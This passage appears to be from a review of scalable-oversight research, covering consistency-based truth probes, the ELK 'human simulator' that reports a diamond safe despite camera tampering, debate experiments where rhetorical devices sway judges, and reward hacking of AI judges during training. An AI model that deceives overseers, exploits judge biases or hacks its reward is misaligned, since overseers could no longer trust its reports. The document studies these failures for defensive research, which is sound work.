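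Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' criticism, and it does answer part of it. In the four political claims, truth and leaning both contain no contradictions, so their scores depend on how well the model predicts each label from the other three. With invented probabilities and α at 50:

| Labelling | Probability the model gives each label | Score |
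|---|---|---|
| Truth, if the model knows the subject well | 0.9 | −21 |
| Political leaning | 0.8 | −45 |
| Truth, if the model is unsure of the subject | 0.7 | −71 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | −139 |

ICM ranks coin-toss labels last by a wide margin, whereas the CCS loss ties them with truth. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems therefore don't carry over to ICM. But the broader problem does, because a model can also pick up political leaning, popular belief, and the opinions of a well-known person from examples. ICM ranks these patterns by how easily the model predicts them, which is another form of salience.

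The ranking favours truth least on the questions where people most need the method. When the model is unsure what is true but confident about what people would say, the popular answers score higher. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. When they tested this with a "right" preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

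Training may also amplify mistakes. A version of ICM for large datasets fine-tunes the model on most of its labels, has it relabel the rest, and repeats this for several rounds. When labels conflict, it keeps the most confident one. If the labels drift towards popular belief in one round, the next round starts from a model fine-tuned on those labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a reward model for a chat assistant, which could then reward the assistant for the same kind of error.

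### The human simulator

The argument that more capable models will make matters worse goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to pictures that look good. Some of these pictures might show the diamond safe on its pedestal because someone has tampered with the camera.

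The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the picture. The developers therefore add a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on simple cases in which people can tell exactly what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- A **direct translator** puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
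- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the simple cases, so they have the same training loss. When the AI's plans become too complicated for people to follow, the direct translator reports the tampering, while the human simulator says that the diamond is safe. If the people who labelled the simple cases made any mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

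Unlike this reporter, CCS doesn't learn from human labels, so it has no human mistakes to copy. But a human simulator also satisfies the CCS loss, since a person who is sure that the diamond is there is also sure that it isn't missing.

The example shows how the error could grow even if the method keeps finding the same feature. Suppose a probe tracks what people believe, so that it is wrong whenever they are. If people are wrong on 5% of the questions developers put to today's model and on 40% of the harder questions put to a later model, the probe's error rate rises from 5% to 40%. Reviewers would also find these mistakes hard to notice, since they would probably have given the same answers.

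A more capable model might also make the direct translator harder to find. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translating between these descriptions is easy, but a more advanced model might represent the world in ways much further from ours. The human simulator doesn't need this translation because it relies only on a model of people.

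Rewarding some other property of the answers may not help. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and reporting one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

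Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail, even an unlikely one. Their report therefore gives reason to think that human simulators are possible, but no estimate of how often training would produce one.

### Few rivals or many

Collin Burns, who led the CCS paper, was more hopeful in 2022. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise his view, a model will have some other truth-like features, but few enough that researchers can list them and identify the right one. Burns expects a model to represent both whether a statement is true and whether people would say it is true, because both help it predict text. A feature for a particular celebrity's opinion would seldom be useful unless the prompt mentioned that person.

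His plan is to find one feature that passes the consistency test, then another that passes but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Even with 1,024 candidates, identifying the right one would take only ten bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining candidates.

Greater capability could make it easier to distinguish a feature for human opinion from a feature for what the model has worked out. On questions that no person can answer, the human-opinion feature should stay near 50%, while the other should give a confident answer. The more a model's abilities exceed people's, the more of these questions it can answer. People are sometimes confidently wrong, but researchers can choose questions that nobody claims to be able to answer.

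This test is a good response to the human simulator but helps much less against a simulated non-human expert. Farquhar and colleagues expect very capable systems to represent the beliefs of many other agents, some as knowledgeable as the systems themselves. A system that doesn't share our goals would probably have a good model of one that does. It might also represent a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the point in question, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. Such a copy would confidently answer questions that people can't, and it would agree with the system on almost everything except that point.

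Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list would be short. Models seem able to store many more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Some features may also appear only with the right prompt, in which case the model's own knowledge might not be on the list.

The two sides differ most over the final choice. Ten well-chosen questions can pick out one of 1,024 candidates only if someone knows the answers. If two candidates differ only on questions people can't check, more labelled questions won't separate them. Burns's test avoids this problem for human opinion because it uses confidence, which can be measured without an answer key. Nobody has proposed an equally simple test for the near-copy.

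### How confident the critics are

Farquhar and colleagues' paper has six authors, five of whom gave their credences in the post. They thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not be directly helpful for carrying out alignment strategies, and they put the figure at 70% for the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency. That class seems to include ICM, but the poll came before ICM's results, which might have changed some minds. Both figures are about usefulness, not about whether the error will grow with capability.

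The researchers were more confident in their doubts about CCS than in those about the wider class of methods, because they had worked with CCS. They had hoped to build a deception detector by comparing what a model says with what a probe finds, and they especially liked that CCS needed no labels. They then found that its loss gave no reason to expect the probe to find knowledge, that simple clustering did about as well, and that small changes to the prompt could change the result. Their doubts about the wider class rest mainly on the argument about simulated agents, for which they say they have no solid empirical evidence.

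They list three things that would change their minds:

- a demonstration, from a model's internal workings, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others;
- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to think it will find the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found.

They consider it moderately plausible that models do store their own knowledge differently. One commenter doubts that a model trained only to imitate human text has any knowledge of its own. On this view, the closest equivalent would be an average of human opinion, before the model adjusts it to suit a particular speaker.

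The team also ran a test similar to the four political claims. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS had found those beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Afterwards, most of the team still put about 90–95% on their original hypothesis that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, and one put 75%, but all were less confident than before the experiment. They thought it moderately likely that their model, Chinchilla, was too weak to detect the political pattern. If so, a stronger model would be more prone to the error. But they also thought it likely that CCS had found no robust direction, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about stronger models.

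## Experiments with people as judges

In several experiments, human judges found the truth more often when two experts argued than when one argued alone. But when researchers gave rhetorical devices to only one debater, the devices also affected the verdicts.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues ran their story experiment in 2023 with 19 people from New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. They chose hard questions, which most readers got wrong after only 45 seconds with the story but readers with unlimited time got right. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so even an ideal judge would probably have scored about 92.5%.

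Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, although consultants quoted more of the story in each round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a lone consultant without quotations, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent can't refute it. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all misjudged consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a lying consultant.

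Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies when the language model GPT-4 was the expert, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely responded to the other side's points. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because judges who spotted a clumsy lie could be confident that the consultant's answer was wrong.

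Michael and colleagues see a trend in these four figures. When skilled people replace a weak AI debater, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If the same thing happens as models improve, debate will become more useful and consultancy more dangerous. The evidence for this is thin. Neither change is statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the counts suggests that a divergence this large would occur about one time in eight even if the type of expert made no difference. GPT-4's training to be honest may also have made it a worse liar than its general ability would suggest. The researchers added consultancies and AI debaters months after the human debates had begun, so the mix of participants changed during the experiment.

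They also reviewed the 24 or so debates that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. In 46%, the honest debater had missed important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after changing their mind. They blamed rhetoric and style in only 8% (two debates), though in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held.

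By this count, judge persuasion bias looks like a minor problem compared with inattention and missed evidence. But a researcher reading a transcript can easily miss rhetoric that swayed the judge without the judge noticing. The dishonest debaters may also have held back unintentionally. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have failed to find strong dishonest strategies.

### Rhetoric on one side at a time

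Liu and colleagues had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in four short detective stories with known culprits, so the experiment didn't rely on anyone noticing the rhetoric. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One debater correctly accuses a guest whose pointed heels could have left the marks in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Each debater lays out facts, argues, and then rebuts. They may interpret the evidence but not invent any.

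They first wrote a plain debate for each story. Then they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four devices:

- **anchoring**, which keeps leading the judge back to the facts in the debater's opening;
- **verbosity**, which makes the case longer than it needs to be;
- **jargon**, which dresses it in legal or forensic language;
- **fallacies**, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.

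Each device appeared in two versions for the true side and two for the false side. Including the plain debates, there were 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The 369 participants were recruited online. Each read one debate without seeing the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the right culprit.

The debater who spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the device and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half of that 17.2-point gap is the 8.6-point shift toward the manipulated side. The shift's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be small or large.

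Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, followed by anchoring at 9.2, jargon at 7.2 and fallacies at 7.1. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own, but that reflects the small sample, about 75 people per device, more than the devices themselves. The study therefore doesn't support ranking them. The verbose version also included an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

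Few participants could tell what had been done to the debate. After the verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some biased arguing, as did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly picked out the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the device. Those who picked out the side had voted for it less often than the rest (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the device. Their lower vote share does not show that warning judges protects them, because the question came after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

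Participants who were familiar with the particular bias fell for it as often as those who weren't, and keen readers of detective stories were, if anything, worse at finding the culprit. Participants who based their verdict on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. In the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%. But participants who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Directing judges to physical evidence might therefore make them more accurate on some cases without making them harder to sway.

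### How far the 8.6 points can be trusted

Liu and colleagues screened the rewritten debates with AI judges, which makes the 8.6 points a poor guide to ordinary debates, but the screening was fairly light. They showed each rewritten debate to six models, kept it if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Even this short search produced rhetoric that worked on people, and training a debater on verdicts would be a much longer search for whatever moves the judge.

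Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side of a debate at a time, so their experiment doesn't test whether rhetoric cancels out when both sides use it. They left the other side's text unchanged, so its rebuttal still answered the plain version of the argument and couldn't respond to the rhetorical device. An opponent who could point out a false dilemma or translate the jargon might have undone much of the effect. In terms of the earlier log-odds model, the study shows that b, the judge's bias toward good rhetoric, isn't zero, but it doesn't show how large the liar's rhetorical advantage would be in a debate between equals.

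Speaking order seemed to matter more than the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and about 32%. But the true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could also have arisen because the first two stories were easier.

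Accuracy varied a lot between stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, it was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. Even if order had no effect, the true side would speak first in both of the easiest stories one time in six. The AI judges showed the opposite pattern on the plain debates, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct for the first pair of stories and 8 of 12 for the second. This is weak evidence against the second pair simply being harder, though AI judges may have order biases of their own.

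This doesn't undermine the 8.6 points, since every device appeared on both sides of every story. But it does complicate the comparison with plain debates, where the first speaker won 70.8% of the time, slightly more than it won with a device on its side. Taken at face value, the devices helped only the second speaker, but just 72 people judged plain debates, so this could well be noise.

### Judges who already hold a belief

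*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have views, unlike the plot of a story they haven't read. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either of them during three rounds. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate. Other sessions used consultancy for comparison.

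In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues count that experiment among those in which debate beat consultancy, but report that its human judges gained less than the judges in their own study. They also consider it a weakness that each participant judged several debates, because one debate could affect the verdict on the next.

In Carro and colleagues' own study, each person judged a single session, and the topics were technologies that most people know little about. For example, a participant might believe that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The debate would then be about a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded some research and lost interest. Someone with the false general belief will tend to pick the false specific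 answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers analysed the verdicts of 507 people in five conditions. In each condition, roughly half held the true general belief and half the false one.

The published percentages for the main comparison correspond to these counts:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
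| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right judges who switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The gain from debate was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). Consultants corrected mistaken judges about as often as debates did, but they also talked nearly half of the correct judges out of the right answer, while debates did this to only one in nine. The opposing debater therefore helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, with no gain in accuracy.

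The two groups weren't perfectly matched. The consultancy group started ten points higher in accuracy and exchanged messages with the consultant, whereas the debate group read a finished transcript. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points, which could easily be chance. The changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, which is harder to attribute to chance (roughly p = 0.03, without correction for other comparisons).

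### Whether 57.6% beats a coin toss

The significance test for debate compares judges' final answers with their earlier ones, so it doesn't show that they ended up better than guessing. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. If all 92 had tossed coins, the number of right answers would be at least that far from half, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

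The starting accuracy of 41.3% also makes the gain look large. If some of those judges had guessed, been unlucky, and then guessed again, their accuracy would have moved back toward 50% whatever they read. Guessing can't explain the whole gain, because it would also have made many more right answers turn wrong than the four that did.

In two other conditions, people also read a debate and answered the same question before discussing it with anyone. Including them brings the total to 324 people, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards (confidence interval about 53% to 64%). Although this pooled analysis was not planned in advance, it suggests that people who read these debates do better than chance, and that the typical gain is closer to ten percentage points than sixteen.

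Prior belief still had a strong influence on people's answers after the debate. In the main debate condition, people with the false general belief went from 20% right to 44%, so most of them still picked the false answer. People with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant separately. Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a different question on the same topic after the debate, to see whether the correction would carry over. They were right 58.4% of the time, which, like the 57.6%, is not distinguishable from chance. This result is consistent with the correction carrying over, but it is weak evidence for it.

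### Voting, discussion and confidence

To test juries, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases after the debate were significant. The accuracies after the debate are about what simple arithmetic predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. The groups were formed only to count votes, so their members could not influence one another.

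Real discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. When one person deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Confident judges seem to be more reliable in some debates than in others. In the pooled debate and discussion data, judges who were at least 85% confident were right three quarters of the time, though only 28% of judges were that confident. In the story experiment, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. But in the detective debates, the most confident participants were right less than half the time, and more confident participants were slightly more likely to have sided with the manipulated debater. Giving confident jurors extra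 votes could therefore make a jury less accurate when their confidence comes from rhetoric.

### When the judges are weaker AI models

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like to use AI models instead. Carro and colleagues tried eight models, all weaker than the debaters on common benchmarks, and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others hardly changed.

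One likely reason is that the larger models already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. To create judges who were wrong more often, they instructed models to hold the false general belief. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

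Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% for the minority and 5% for the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%).

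The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where different models played different characters. In these panels, 19% of correct minority judges gave in, compared with 26% of mistaken ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Because Carro and colleagues varied the models and the characters together, they can't say which helped. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference in any format, which is roughly what the theory of correlated errors would predict for identical judges.

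Those figures describe juries judging ordinary claims. The debaters defended statements that the researchers had written and no outside expert had checked. They couldn't steer the argument toward a claim that most of the jury would get wrong.

### How debate can help while rhetoric moves verdicts

Carro and colleagues found that people judged correctly more often after a debate than before it. Both debaters were the same model with the same instruction to be persuasive, so neither had a built-in advantage in style. Liu and colleagues kept the evidence nearly constant and found that judges' verdicts changed when the rhetoric switched sides. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different effects. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition and didn't ask judges for an opinion before the debate, so their data can't show whether the debate itself helped.

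A rough calculation combines the two findings. Suppose a debate with evenly matched rhetoric produces the right verdict 57.6% of the time, and a device adds 0.37 to the log-odds of whichever side uses it, the value Liu and colleagues estimated. The judge would then be right 66% of the time when the honest debater uses the device and 49% of the time, no better than guessing, when the liar does. If both sides use the device equally often, average accuracy stays at about 57%, and an experiment that measures only accuracy will not detect the bias. This assumes that an effect found in detective puzzles carries over to questions about technology, which nobody has checked.

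How far rhetoric shifts verdicts also depends on how strongly the evidence favors one side. In the plain detective debates, 37 of 72 people (51%) named the right culprit. Liu and colleagues had chosen as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious, so the evidence was almost evenly balanced and rhetoric had an unusually good chance of changing the verdict. In a debate that judges get right 84% of the time, as in the story experiment, the same 0.37 would shift verdicts by about 5 percentage points instead of 8.6. Judges in the story experiment also had verified quotations, could question the debaters, and learned the right answer after every debate, whereas the people who judged detective puzzles and technologies each read one finished debate with no verified quotations.

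So the danger depends largely on how often the liar has the better rhetoric. Liu and colleagues set that frequency themselves when they assigned the rhetorical devices, and none of the AI debaters in these four studies had trained on the judges' verdicts.

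## Experiments in which debaters are made stronger or trained to win

To find out whether debate improves with capability, researchers have to make the debaters more skilled while keeping the judge the same. Some have a model write several arguments and use the one that seems most likely to win. Others train the model on the judge's verdicts. Training is the harder test because it can teach a model tactics it would almost never have tried, whereas picking from its arguments only finds tactics it already uses sometimes.

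### Choosing the best of sixteen arguments

When GPT-4 played the experts in the story experiment, having an opponent made no measurable difference to the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with hidden science-fiction stories and verified quotations, but made their AI debaters more persuasive. In their main comparison, a debater wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which hadn't read the story and so stood in for the judge, picked the most convincing version. This technique, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't require an answer key.

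Khan and colleagues then held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. They also rated each debater separately for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate if that model had a high rating.

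In consultancy, unlike in debate, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness improves the arguments for wrong answers more. Debaters' arguments for wrong answers may have improved too, but their opponents' replies also improved.

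With the best-of-16 experts, the judges' accuracy was as follows:

| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so much of debate's advantage came from giving the judge information it would otherwise have lacked. Khan and colleagues checked this by changing what the debaters could submit. The AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the liar on balance, even though more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate in the same experiment.

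The better debaters were persuasive partly because they used more verified quotations, and longer ones, than the weaker debaters did. Khan and colleagues' AI judges favoured long arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the researchers capped the length and had the judge assess each debate in both orders. The finding that persuasion leads to truth applies to persuasion under these rules, with real quotations available.

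### When the judge has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks. In six of them, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images. Debate again beat consultancy, but consultancy is an easy baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate did much less well against the judge answering alone.

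On the five text-only tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results depended on the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, though in that case the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

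The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker too. Picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's Elo rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Selection may have improved style on both sides, with the effects cancelling out, or selecting from only four arguments may have been too weak to reveal much. Every debater had an advantage when defending the correct answer, but on tasks without hidden text the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating.

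The Google DeepMind study also covers cases where a model argues for the answer it would have picked itself, which is closer to how training would work. The model picked the correct answer on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without it, and 71% of questions about images. A judge who heard only a consultant tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On questions with hidden text, the judge was more accurate overall with the consultant than in debate, because most of the answers it accepted were correct.

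Which protocol is better therefore depends on its purpose. Trusting the model works well for getting as many correct verdicts as possible when the model is usually right. But it is dangerous when the verdicts are used as a training signal, because training then rewards the model's mistakes as much as its correct answers.

### Debaters who don't believe their own argument

As with GPT-4 in the story experiment, honesty training may have weakened the debaters arguing for wrong answers in both studies. Khan and colleagues saw debaters concede when assigned the wrong answer. If future models lie more fluently, today's results could overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth.

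Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side each of four models consistently took on 145 moral and other questions with no agreed answer. They then had the models argue for and against that side in front of a weaker AI judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view. But when another model compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

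This odd combination could arise if the judge and the debaters mostly agreed on these questions, because the side a debater agreed with would then tend to win even with the worse argument. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated judgments on a question, whichever models were arguing. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. It does show that models adapt to their audience, since they often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own when the researchers described a judge with opposing views.

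### When a critic helps a weak judge

In a real training run, a model would usually propose an answer of its own, and a second model would check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this format on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the proposer, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

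They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. One F1 score measures how well the judge identifies correct answers, the other how well it identifies wrong ones. For either class,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A judge who approves everything gets zero on the wrong answers, however many of the answers are right. Debate changed the macro-F1 of five judges by the following amounts:

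| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

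The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small changes are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors, and the judges largely stopped checking once they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's objection, treating it as testimony.

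Most of debate's benefit came from catching wrong answers. A proposer's explanation makes a correct solution easier to recognise but also makes a wrong one easier to accept, so a judge who hears only the proposer accepts too many answers. The critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3–10.0 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. Opus 4.5, however, rejected too many correct answers before it heard any arguments. For that judge, the largest change in the number of verdicts came from accepting more correct answers.

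Accepting wrong answers is the worse error in training, because it rewards the model for flawed work. The critics in this study rarely invented objections, and most of their own mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. But they had not been trained to win.

Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same three researchers that adds a mathematics task, describes the dividing line as a threshold in the judge's capability. This fits the programming results, where only the strongest judge gained, but the puzzle judges gained just as much despite solving far fewer problems on their own. That doesn't rule out a threshold, because the puzzles are harder, so the raw scores aren't comparable, and a judge's willingness to check an argument may itself be a sign of capability.

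Later rounds made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it read the rebuttals.

### From selection to training

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a 2026 post by Gould and colleagues, used best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training. The team worries that, on questions that are hard to check, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate. Selecting answers that did well in debate improved accuracy in programming, puzzles and formal proofs. Strong selection could also overfit to the judge, picking answers because they appealed to that judge's quirks, but extra rounds of debate reduced this problem. Selecting the critic's arguments as well as the proposer's brought no measurable further gain.

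Best-of-N is a fair stand-in for mild training, but a tactic that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts will almost never appear among 16 samples. If that tactic appears once during reinforcement learning, training can reward it and make it the model's usual behaviour.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also from Google DeepMind, describes the fullest test so far of debate under real training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge provides the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, and here it takes the form of judge hacking.

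The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which they call the policy, on competition-style mathematics problems. They froze the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so it could not learn from being fooled. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

They compared three sources of reward:

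1. In the single-player baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the reward is the share of votes in favour.
2. In debate, the policy also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short objection before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
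3. With verified reward, an answer key replaces the judge. This shows roughly what the policy could achieve if the judge never made a mistake.

The same network plays generator and critic and learns from both roles. In each role, it reasons privately before writing the text that the judge sees. In the baseline and debate runs, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

They measured the quality of the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

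MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

An example with invented numbers shows why MCC is useful here. Suppose the policy gives 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, and then learns to make all its answers more convincing without getting more of them right:

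| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The reward has risen by a third. The judge's accuracy still looks good because most of the answers are correct and the judge accepts nearly all of them, but the MCC shows that its verdicts now contain little information. The researchers therefore define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

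### What the critic prevented

In the baseline, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy took longer to peak and then stayed near its highest level.

The peak accuracies on the validation problems were:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
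| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

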